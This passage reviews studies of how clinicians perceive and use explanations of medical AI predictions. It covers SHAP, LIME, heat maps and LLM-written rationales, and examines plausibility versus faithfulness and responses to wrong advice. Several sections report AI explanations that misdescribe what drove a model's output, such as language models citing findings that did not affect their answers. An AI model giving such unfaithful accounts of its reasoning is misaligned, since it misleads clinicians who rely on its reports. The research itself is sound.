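Fifteen people preferred the written rationale and 12 preferred LIME, a form of feature importance. Calling that preference "strong" overstates it, because if all 27 had chosen by coin toss, the split would have been at least this uneven about 70% of the time. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and participants complained that the highlights included words such as "of" and "with".

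The rationales did get the best ratings for being understandable and reasonable, and 18 people said the rationales increased their confidence, against 12 for LIME. However, Hou and Wang got them from GPT-4, a separate and by now old language model. They gave it the admission note and asked for the top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome. GPT-4 had no information about how the prediction model had reached its prediction. If the prediction model had relied on some quirk of the hospital's note-taking, the rationale would probably still have mentioned the patient's age and recent cardiac arrest.

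The comparison was therefore between an account of the model and evidence about the patient. The surgeon on the telephone would choose the evidence, and it's not surprising that many nurses did too. Newer language models would presumably write more convincing rationales, which would be more popular but no more faithful to the model. Clinicians who use these rationales may believe they are reading the model's reasons, when another program wrote them to support the same conclusion.

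Speed counted in favour of the highlights. Of the 12 people who preferred LIME, nine thought it would save considerable or significant time, while those who preferred the rationales were more divided. One participant who valued the depth of the written rationales still said, "Highlight saves time and we need that."

### The numbers or the picture

A clinician who dislikes a SHAP chart may dislike the Shapley values or just the bar chart. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these reactions in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, on QCancer, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. Occlusion-1 sets one feature to a healthy baseline value, keeps the others fixed and reports how much the output changes.

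For the man in the high-dependency unit, Occlusion-1 would give 20 points to lactate and 30 to the vasopressor, compared with Shapley values of 15 and 25. The two scores add up to 50, although his risk is only 40 points above the starting value, because the method counts the 10 points from the interaction twice. But the doctor can subtract the lactate bar from 50% and get 30%, which is what the model would output for a normal lactate. The double counting can be much larger. One of the study's invented patients, a 65-year-old heavy smoker who has difficulty swallowing, has a predicted risk of 31.9%, but her six Occlusion-1 scores add up to about 108 points.

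Rago and colleagues showed these explanations to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP as a chart. Half of each group also saw Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as sentences, for example that difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.793%. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The table gives Occlusion-1's advantage over the SHAP chart, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant.

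| Occlusion-1 shown as | Public: understanding | Public: trust | Students: understanding | Students: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.57* |
| Text | 0.80* | 0.46* | 0.67* | 0.23 |

Among the public, the simpler numbers did not improve understanding when shown in a chart, but they did when put into words. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often what matters. The medical students' results fit that conclusion less well. The students rated the Occlusion-1 chart about as highly as the text and trusted it more than the SHAP chart, so content may have mattered more to them. With 69 students divided between two comparisons, the study was too small to settle whether it did. The study also did not test SHAP in words, which would have been the most helpful comparison. Rago and colleagues could not think of a short sentence that described a Shapley value both fairly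 and comprehensibly.

They then gave participants four definitions and asked which one described the percentages they had just seen. For SHAP, about one in four students chose correctly, which is no better than guessing, though they had rated their understanding of the SHAP charts at 6.2 out of 10. Their results for Occlusion-1 were above chance, but the difference between the methods could have been luck. Most of the students could easily name the most important feature on a chart, because they could read the order of the bars without knowing what the lengths meant.

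Brown and colleagues' figures for understanding are also self-reported, so the nurses and physicians who said they understood attribution best may have understood it in the same limited way. That might be enough for a doctor who only wants to know which results to look at again, but it would not be enough for one who subtracts one bar from the total.

### Asking whether trust went up

Developers who publish a new medical model rarely ask clinicians about its explanations. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies on the heart, in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals. When developers do ask, clinicians tend to respond enthusiastically. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects abnormal heart rhythms from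 a wearable device and uses a language model to turn SHAP scores into a short report. Of the 12 cardiologists who assessed it, 11 said that their trust in the system had increased. In another such survey, from the paper that offered forecasts about lowering cholesterol, ten doctors gave a SHAP summary 4.5 out of 5.

With only 12 raters, 11 favourable answers are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to nearly 100%. A larger problem is that people who have just seen an explanation tend to agree that it helped. Brown and colleagues' participants agreed, on average, that all three types of explanation had increased their trust, including the type they liked least.

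In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) avoided that question by measuring attitudes twice. They asked 23 British health professionals to decide whether to admit fictional cancer patients with covid-19, using a tool that scored the severity of the illness. For the first five patients, participants saw only the score and a recommendation. For the next five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot of how past patients had fared. Participants answered the same questions about the tool after each set.

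Beforehand, 20 of the 23 had said they wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 18 found the SHAP chart easy to read. Yet the explanations did not significantly change participants' trust, satisfaction, understanding or willingness to use the tool in practice. Individual responses differed, with about a third of participants more satisfied with the explanations and nearly a quarter less satisfied. Those who felt less reassured by the tool outnumbered those who felt more reassured. Wysocki and colleagues' sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and nine participants rushed through the questionnaire. Even so, their result casts doubt on a survey in which nearly everyone reports more trust.

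Rago and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with QCancer that had a similar result. A chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction made general practitioners no more likely to trust the algorithm or follow its advice.

### What acceptance depends on

The clearest contrast is between the cardiologists, who praised a chart of blood tests they use every day, and the lung cancer doctors, who could not use a list of organ measurements. Familiarity with the features probably explains much of the difference. But the two groups looked at different software and answered different questions, and none of these studies showed the same clinicians two explanations of one prediction, one using familiar features and the other unfamiliar ones.

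Clinicians' preferences also follow the way they work. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, had ten Italian specialists compare three types of explanation for predictions of whether covid-19 patients needed a hospital bed. The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP for 72% of the cases they rated. The emergency doctors preferred it for only 44%, and a small decision tree for 36%. One of them said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Nurses, radiologists and surgeons may also have good reasons to want different explanations from the same software.

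Whether clinicians accept feature importance depends at least as much on the task as on their profession. The epilepsy physicians rated an attribution sentence well as something to read but poorly as something to say. Clinicians with little time tend to like bars and highlights, and some also want the option of opening a counterfactual or a written account when a prediction looks odd. Eight of the 15 heart specialists asked for such a combination. The evidence on format is thinner because the only study that changed the presentation while keeping the numbers the same included no practising doctors.

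By these standards, the doctor looking after the man in the high-dependency unit would probably welcome the chart. The unit deals with lactate and vasopressors every day, the bars take seconds to read, and nobody is asking the doctor to defend the model to a colleague. Whether the chart would change anything is much less certain. Most of these studies measured what clinicians said about explanations, and the few that looked at what clinicians did found modest effects or none. In Brown and colleagues' survey, even attribution changed the rank of fewer than one feature per patient, on average. The general practitioners were no more likely to follow QCancer's advice when they had a chart. In Wysocki and colleagues' study of decisions to admit or discharge, participants who agreed with the tool decided in a median of 38 seconds with explanations and 48 without, but they had also had more practice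 with the tool by the time they saw explanations.

Bergomi and colleagues also asked their specialists whether they agreed with each prediction. They had chosen cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, and had told the specialists that some predictions were mistaken. The specialists still agreed with 86% of the predictions. The three who already knew something about AI agreed with 70 to 80%, even though only half were correct. Since none of the specialists saw the predictions without explanations, we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to their agreement.

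## How clinicians judge whether an explanation is plausible

The specialists in Bergomi and colleagues' study may have accepted wrong predictions partly because the reasons shown with them looked sensible. A doctor at the bedside usually can't test whether a chart describes the model correctly, but can compare it with medical knowledge and with the patient. For the man in the high-dependency unit, the doctor would ask whether they would have looked at lactate and the vasopressor first, and whether it makes sense that each raises his risk.

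### Feature, direction and size

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes software that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the factors behind each dose. Three endocrinologists reviewed the lists for 40 cases. For each factor, they judged separately whether it affects the dose at all, whether it pushes the dose in the right direction, and whether the size of its effect is suitable.

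In the first version of the explanations, 89.8% of the items named a feature that the experts considered relevant. Only 63.3% also had the right direction, and 52.5% had a suitable size as well. A list of feature names without signs would therefore have hidden the 26.5% of items that named a relevant feature but gave a direction the experts disagreed with.

The size of a feature's contribution is probably the hardest part to judge. Any intensive care doctor would object to a chart in which high lactate lowered the risk, but few could say whether it should add 15 points or 20.

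### Fourteen clinicians and two lists of reasons

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool much like the one in the man's unit. The tool predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early warning score. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and ended with two cases from real hospital records. The model's prediction was correct in both cases. Beside each prediction, the clinicians saw two lists of the three main factors behind it, each from a different explanation method.

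For one patient, method 1 ranked the vital sign that set off the warning first, while method 2 did not include it among its three factors. For the other patient, both methods listed the triggering sign but ranked it differently. Rahman and colleagues describe the explanations as differing in how correct they were, but this is true only in the sense that some agreed better with what happened to the patient. The model might still have predicted the warning from something else.

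The table gives the number of clinicians who raised each point.

| Point | Clinicians (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Agreement with their own thinking builds trust in the tool | 12 |
| An explanation should prompt them to review the patient, alongside everything else they know | 12 |
| The tool should show trends in the patient's physiology instead of routine facts such as length of stay | 10 |
| It should include the patient's history and other illnesses | 9 |
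| Explanations should fit their own mental model | 7 |
| They trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations | 6 |
| Different explanations can lead to the same decision | 3 |

These were open interviews, so the figures count only the people who mentioned a view. The eight people who did not say they put the prediction first might well have agreed if asked.

The remark about length of stay concerns usefulness more than plausibility. A senior nurse pointed out that everyone already knows patients who stay longer have more complications, so listing length of stay adds little, unlike the physiological variables. But if the model relies heavily on the number of days in hospital, the doctor needs to know that. Suppose the man's 50% came mostly from this being his third day on the unit. If the chart left this out to make room for his blood pressure, it would look more medical, but the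 doctor would wrongly think the prediction reflected his condition that evening.

A feature-importance method can only score the inputs the model receives, so clinicians who want more history can get it more easily from the conversation around the chart than from the chart itself. If the model has no record of the man's previous heart attack, no explanation of its output can mention it. Clinicians who find a list implausible because something is missing may have found a gap in the model's inputs.

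Plausibility also depends on who is judging. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, makes this point and adds that a question may have several valid explanations. Of the clinicians shown the list of organ measurements for cachexia, only the nuclear medicine specialists felt able to assess it. In the Australian interviews, a senior neonatal doctor said that method 2 made much more sense because "it fits with my ground truth". If the doctor was referring to the patient for whom method 2 missed the triggering sign, the doctor preferred the list that agreed less with what happened.

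### Why the disagreement worried them so little

Most of the 14 clinicians were not troubled that the two methods gave different reasons. A senior doctor could think of many occasions when different pieces of evidence had led to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would always take a warning seriously and look for the cause, even if the explanation was poor. Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians tolerate some disagreement as long as the prediction is accurate and the explanations make clinical sense.

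This is reasonable if the factors are evidence about the patient, since one colleague may worry about a patient's breathing and another about the blood pressure, and both may be right. It is less reasonable if the factors are supposed to describe the model, because when two methods answer the same question about one model and name different main factors, at least one of them is misleading. The clinicians seem to have read the lists as pointers to what they should check, and a second list as more things to check.

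The clinicians also risked nothing by ignoring the explanations, since both predictions were correct. Rahman and colleagues suggest that later studies should include predictions that look plausible but conflict with what the clinician expects. The researchers recruited partly through their own collaborators and showed a mock-up on a screen, so the interviews are better evidence of how clinicians think about disagreement than of what they would do about it during a shift.

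The disagreement between explanation methods can be large. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) applies several methods to the same models of heart tracings. Some assign a lot of importance to the ST segment, a stretch of the tracing that doctors examine for signs of a heart attack, and others assign it almost none. Because the models and recordings are the same, the difference must come from the methods. A low score could mean that the model ignores the ST segment or that the method fails to show that the model uses it. Even someone who knows what cardiologists look for cannot tell which from the score.

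The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a study in which Stenwig and colleagues compared several models that predict death in intensive care. The models' SHAP rankings often disagreed with each other and with medical theory. Some models with implausible rankings were still good at predicting which patients would die.

### Plausible lists that misdescribe the model

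Plausibility tests compare an explanation with what people already believe. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), for instance, checks whether the highlighted measurements are ones that a standard intensive care score counts as severe. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues against such tests because this prior knowledge is unrelated to the model. A program that traces the outlines in a photograph produces a picture that looks like an explanation without using the model.

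In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audits small language models that return probabilities instead of text. In one task, the models read invented emergency notes and decided how urgently each patient needed care. Delaunay had planted the clinical signs in each note, such as a blood pressure of 68/40, and so knew which words an explanation should highlight.

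Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and records how far the model's probability falls, much as Occlusion-1 does with patient features. KernelSHAP instead estimates Shapley values from several hundred combinations of words. For one small model, 55.1% of the words that leave-one-out ranked highest were in the sentences with clinical signs, compared with 48.3% for KernelSHAP and 32.5% for a random ranking. Leave-one-out was the best method when judged by the expected keywords.

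Delaunay then deleted the top-ranked words together and measured how far the probability fell. If a ranking is faithful, removing its top words should change the output a lot. Leave-one-out did clearly worse than KernelSHAP on this test because signs are often redundant. Suppose a drooping face and slurred speech are each enough to make the model answer "immediate". Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out scores both zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

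One of the notes, which is close to this case, describes a 31-year-old man who has had a drooping face and slurred speech for 40 minutes. The model gives "immediate" a probability of 98.7%, and deleting any single word changes that by less than one percentage point. The five words that leave-one-out ranks highest include "glasses", from a sentence about reading glasses, and "insistence", from a sentence about a relative who insisted on an ambulance. KernelSHAP's top five include "slurred", "sudden" and "droop". For this patient, the more faithful method also gave the more sensible list, contrary to the average result.

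The gap of about seven percentage points in keyword matches comes from at most 40 invented notes, and no clinician took part. The audit is good evidence that the two standards can rank methods differently, though it doesn't show how often they do.

Language models that write out their own reasons can also cite sensible findings that played no part in the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests whether the medical terms that models cite affect their answers. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms affected the answer. Anatomical terms had the highest rate, at 31.8%. In one case, the model cited the child's unusual physical features and the mother's drug use, but its answer depended on a heart defect, a named genetic syndrome and an underactive gland. A doctor who read the whole list would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

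More plausible explanations are sometimes also more faithful. Lago and colleagues compared two kinds of heat map on 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. The heat maps that overlapped better with the lesions also did better on tests of faithfulness. The model was trained to find lesions, so it presumably relied on much the same part of the image as a radiologist would. A faithful explanation will look sensible when the model relies on sensible things, but clinicians want an explanation partly because they don't know whether it does.

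### What an odd list may mean

An implausible explanation may accurately describe a bad model, as when LIME highlighted the snow around a husky that a classifier had mistaken for a wolf. It can also reflect a real pattern in the data, as when a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, who had received more intensive care.

A third possibility is that the explanation method is at fault. In the insulin study, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both gave a lot of weight to earlier insulin injections, including ones that did not match the type of dose the model was predicting. For some kinds of insulin, they gave little weight to blood glucose. He and colleagues took this conflict with medical knowledge as a sign that the methods needed improving. They may be right, but the model could also have been copying past prescriptions and giving too little weight to glucose.

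They then built medical knowledge into the explanation. Their method, like KernelSHAP, runs the model on many altered copies of the patient's record and fits a set of scores to the results. It also scores pairs of features, so it can show interactions that a SHAP chart leaves out. The added step penalises scores that break rules drawn from guidelines and experts. In simplified form, the software looks for the scores that minimise

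$$\text{mismatch with the model} + \lambda \times \text{violations of medical rules}$$

where λ sets how much the rules count. With λ at zero, the scores fit the model as well as they can. As λ grows, the software accepts a worse fit in return for scores that doctors will find reasonable.

One patient's insulin dose before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3 the day before, and his glucose after lunch had gone up from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would take that as a reason to give more insulin. The original explanation showed the combination lowering the recommended dose, and the revised one showed it raising the dose. The rules changed only the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model really was lowering the dose because of that combination, the revision hid a dangerous error that the original explanation had revealed.

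After the revision, the overlap between the top ten items and the experts' own choices rose from 58.6% to 80.6%, and the share of items with the right feature, direction and size by the experts' standards rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. These figures measure agreement with the kind of knowledge that He and colleagues had just built in, so they were likely to rise whether or not the explanations became more faithful. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, criticize using plausibility to judge explanations, and this case shows why, since a developer can improve the score without learning anything about the model.

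### Shuffled reasons

He and colleagues also tested how bad explanations affect doctors. In the main experiment, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the software's recommended dose, and finally with both that dose and the revised explanation. At least a week separated the stages. The average difference between their doses and an expert panel's fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, though the last drop was not statistically significant. Confidence rose at each stage, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

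In the last stage, the researchers replaced the explanations for ten cases with faulty ones, without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the features and their scores so that each feature had a score belonging to another, and experts checked that none of the results happened to be plausible. The recommended dose still came from the same model.

He and colleagues measured the benefit with a combined score for accuracy and confidence. With the shuffled explanations, the benefit shrank and in some cases became a loss. The four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience, did worst.

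The clinicians must have been reading the explanations, because otherwise shuffling them would have made no difference. The experiment also suggests a risk in judging a prediction by whether its explanation is plausible. The advice was no worse than before, but clinicians gained less from it when its explanation made no sense. A faithful explanation of a good but unusual model might have the same effect. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the size of the harm is very uncertain, and a combined score doesn't show whether the doses got worse or the clinicians just felt less sure. The shuffled lists were also wrong in ways that an expert could see, so the experiment didn't test false explanations that look right.

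Junior staff may want explanations most, but they also have less knowledge with which to recognise a bad one. Two of the Australian clinicians said the need for explanations depends on experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, thought juniors need them more than senior staff do.

### Findings that are enough for the decision

A doctor's sense that a list "looks right" is hard to check or repeat. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, turn part of that judgment into a test a computer can run. They use abductive explanations, each of which is a minimal set of the patient's findings that guarantees the model's decision. Any other patient with those findings would get the same decision, whatever else was true of them, and dropping any finding would remove the guarantee.

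Suppose a simple model gives 2 points for a rigid abdomen, 1 for high lactate and 1 for more than two days in hospital, and raises an alert at 2 points. The man has all three findings, so he scores 4. To find an abductive explanation, the software fixes some of his findings, lets the others vary, and checks whether the alert could disappear.

| Findings held fixed | Lowest possible score | Alert guaranteed? |
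|---|---|---|
| Rigid abdomen | 2 | Yes |
| High lactate | 1 | No |
| More than two days in hospital | 1 | No |
| High lactate and more than two days in hospital | 2 | Yes |

His alert therefore has two abductive explanations, the rigid abdomen alone and the high lactate together with the length of stay. A rigid abdomen plus high lactate also guarantees the alert, but that set isn't minimal because the abdomen is enough.

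The next step is to compare these sets with what clinicians call critical symptoms, findings that are enough for a doctor to act on without any others. For example, a rigid abdomen soon after bowel surgery can mean that the join has leaked. Sonna and Grastien call the model's decision aligned with clinical reasoning only if every abductive explanation contains the critical finding. The model in the example fails this test because it would have raised the same alert for a man with a soft abdomen.

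A feature-importance chart that compared this patient with one who had none of the findings would give the abdomen a score of +2 and each of the other findings +1. A surgeon would see the most worrying sign at the top, with the right direction and a sensible size, and would have no reason to suspect that the alert didn't depend on it.

The strict test is too demanding, though. Doctors often have more than one good reason for a decision, and a model that would also respond to something else isn't necessarily wrong. Sonna and Grastien accept this and propose a weaker test, which requires only one abductive explanation to include the critical finding. The example passes, but so could a model that would also raise an alert for an absurd reason, because the weaker test doesn't check the other explanations. A clinician would probably do better to read all the sets than to rely on either test, but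 with dozens of features there may be far too many to read.

The guarantee also applies only to the model. It covers every combination of values, including ones no real patient has, but it doesn't show that the man is in danger.

Sonna and Grastien tried the strict test on public data. They searched the records for critical findings, meaning combinations that never occurred in people without the disease, rather than having clinicians supply them. The models classified all the critical cases correctly. The best heart disease model passed the alignment test in more than 94% of these cases, but the best breast cancer model passed in only about 14%.

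These percentages don't measure agreement with doctors, because the rules themselves look wrong. The breast cancer rule treats cell nuclei with few indentations and a low texture score as certain to be cancer, although smooth outlines usually suggest a benign tumour. The labels are probably reversed, since the paper counts 357 of the 569 tumours as positive, and 357 is the number of benign tumours in this widely used data set. The heart disease rule similarly counts the absence of affected major vessels as evidence of disease. A pathologist or cardiologist would have noticed these problems within seconds. Judging plausibility is valuable for catching this kind of error, where an explanation contradicts well-established knowledge.

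### Why agreement is weak evidence

A plausible explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is right. It is evidence only if plausible explanations accompany right predictions more often than wrong ones. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) tests this with 16 kinds of heat map for brain tumour scans, and reports that how plausible the heat maps looked did not indicate whether the model's decisions were good.

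Agreement between the doctor and the model has a similar weakness. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 patients in 100. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 64 | 32 | 4 | 64 of 68 (94%) |
| Mostly shared mistakes | 75 | 10 | 15 | 75 of 90 (83%) |

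In the second row, agreement is hardly better evidence than the doctor's opinion alone. The doctor and the model are likely to make the same mistakes because they work from the same record. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, another patient's lactate result will mislead both, and a chart showing that the model relied on lactate will look convincing.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks, makes this worse. Twelve of the 14 clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study said that agreement with their own thinking makes them trust a tool. This is natural, but it means that clinicians trust software most easily when it adds least to what they already think. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, evaluators' trust in a recommendation was higher when their final decision was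 closer to it, with correlations of 0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70 for liver cancer. These correlations don't show whether agreement led to trust or trust led to agreement.

Advice that contradicts a doctor often has little effect. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with dermatologists. When their first answer was wrong and the software's was right, they switched to the software's answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. When they were right and the software was wrong, they kept their own answer in 86% of cases. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but so would sensibly changing one's mind only for a very good reason. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 10 of 57 studies described clinicians relying too much on software, favouring advice that confirmed their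 views, or deferring to automated advice. Because the review groups these problems together, the figure doesn't show how common confirmation bias is.

The man's two bars fit both a leaking bowel and the effects of adrenaline, so two doctors who disagree about the cause could each feel surer after seeing them. Either doctor would learn more from a chart that showed something they had missed. If his chart had also shown a large contribution from a falling platelet count, for example, they could check his blood results and decide whether the fall fits a leak, the drug or something else. Four of the Australian clinicians thought a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it, and one senior doctor said such an explanation would make them rethink.

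## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong predictions

An explanation that makes a doctor reconsider a prediction is useful if the prediction is wrong and harmful if it is right. The Australian interviews couldn't show which happens more often, because the model was right about both patients. To find out, researchers have to give clinicians some wrong predictions and see how they respond.

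### What a fair test needs

The test also needs some clinicians who see the same predictions without explanations. It needs separate results for right and wrong predictions too, because an average of the two can hide a large difference between them.

Suppose an AI answers a diagnostic question correctly for 80 of 100 patients. A doctor accepts its answer for 70% of the patients and relies on their own judgement for the rest, where they are right 60% of the time. Of the 80 patients with correct advice, the doctor accepts it for 56 and gets 14.4 of the other 24 right unaided, which makes 70.4. Of the 20 with wrong advice, the doctor rejects it for six and gets 3.6 of those right. The total is 74 correct answers.

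Suppose an explanation persuades the doctor to accept 85% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct when the advice is right | Correct when the advice is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right in 80 cases, doctor accepts 70% | 70.4 of 80 | 3.6 of 20 | 74 |
| AI right in 80 cases, doctor accepts 85% | 75.2 of 80 | 1.8 of 20 | 77 |
| AI right in 50 cases, doctor accepts 70% | 44 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 53 |
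| AI right in 50 cases, doctor accepts 85% | 47 of 50 | 4.5 of 50 | 51.5 |
| AI right in 80 cases, doctor accepts 85% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones | 75.2 of 80 | 5.4 of 20 | 80.6 |

With the better AI, the explanation raises the total from 74 to 77, but the doctor catches half as many of the AI's mistakes. A study that reported only the total would make the explanation look successful. With an AI that is right only half the time, the same explanation lowers the total. In the last row, the doctor accepts more of the right advice and less of the wrong, which is what supporters of explanations hope for.

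If the doctor accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the arithmetic reduces to

$$\text{accuracy} = f\,a + (1-f)\,h$$

where f is the share of answers the doctor accepts, a is the AI's accuracy and h is the doctor's own. Accepting more advice raises the total whenever the AI is more accurate than the doctor, whatever made the doctor accept it. A gold star beside each answer would work as well as an explanation if doctors found it equally persuasive. Real cases are messier, because patients who fool the AI may also be harder than average for the doctor.

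### Heat maps that showed the bias

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues came close to a fair test of whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong predictions. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and showed them information about real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They assessed two patients without help, three with ratings from a reasonably accurate AI model, and three with ratings from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps meant to explain the ratings.

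The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. The model's heat maps revealed this bias by highlighting bone, whose density falls with age, and other areas outside the lungs.

| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, rating only | +2.9 points |
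| Accurate model, rating and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, rating only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, rating and heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps offset roughly a fifth of the drop in clinicians' performance caused by the biased models. That could be chance, since the plausible range for their effect ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even with a 7.2-point gain, clinicians would have done worse with the biased AI than with no AI.

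This result counts against the argument that explanations expose absurd predictions. Bone is about as irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia as snow is to identifying a wolf, and clinicians could see the highlighted bone on the screen. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A coloured patch over the collarbone doesn't show a doctor that the model is responding to age. A feature list with "age 80 or over" at the top would, and many more clinicians might have objected to it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on heat maps to reveal a model's bias, but weaker evidence against relying on lists of named features.

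### Explanations written by language models

Written reasons avoid the problem of interpreting a coloured patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of advice from GPT-4 on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, one saw a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, one saw step-by-step reasoning, and one saw the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

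Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists' improved ability to judge whether the model was right. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model.

| | Plain diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
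|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Diagnosis and explanation both wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

When the model was completely wrong, radiologists who had read its reasoning followed it as often as those who had seen only the diagnosis, so the reasoning didn't help them catch mistakes. Those who had read the reasoning did follow correct diagnoses more often, especially when the explanation contained errors. This suggests that the explanations persuaded radiologists more than they helped them check the diagnosis.

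Part of the gain came from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain answer. After a statistical adjustment for this difference, radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning still did better. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

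The list's poor results are surprising because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. This is plausible, but the figures for wrong advice come from four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed between formats.

A larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared four kinds of support for people looking at photographs of skin conditions: a bare prediction, a heat map, similar images, and a paragraph from a language model justifying the prediction. In one experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from an ordinary mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10.

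When the AI was right, the written explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the bare prediction. When the AI was wrong, the written explanation lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the bare prediction. Because the AI was usually right, the written explanation raised accuracy more on average, by 7.7 points against 4.8. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right half the time, the written explanation would lower their accuracy by about 4 points and the bare prediction would lower it by 3. The two would have the same average effect at an AI accuracy of about 58%. The participants were not clinicians, but their results show the pattern in the 100-patient example more clearly than any study of doctors does.

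In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that training protected the physicians.

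That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time could not do much worse even by accepting every wrong prediction. The written explanations did make physicians more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with them, against 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when to be unsure may ask a dermatologist, which the experiment didn't allow.

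### What the reviews found

The evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

Results from the 45 studies are much more consistent for wrong advice, which usually lowered clinicians' accuracy with or without an explanation. In three studies, accuracy fell further when the wrong prediction came with an explanation than when it was shown alone. In two, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice. One study found both effects, as in the second row of the 100-patient table. More encouragingly, clinicians in two studies trusted the software less after seeing it explain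 incorrect advice.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports more favorable results. Of 53 studies with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits, 22 reported problems such as extra mental effort or overreliance, and some reported both. The review counted easier interpretation as a benefit, not only better diagnosis, and it included confidence scores, which can help a doctor without explaining anything. It also set no minimum number of participants. Neither review combined effect sizes, so small studies count as much as large ones.

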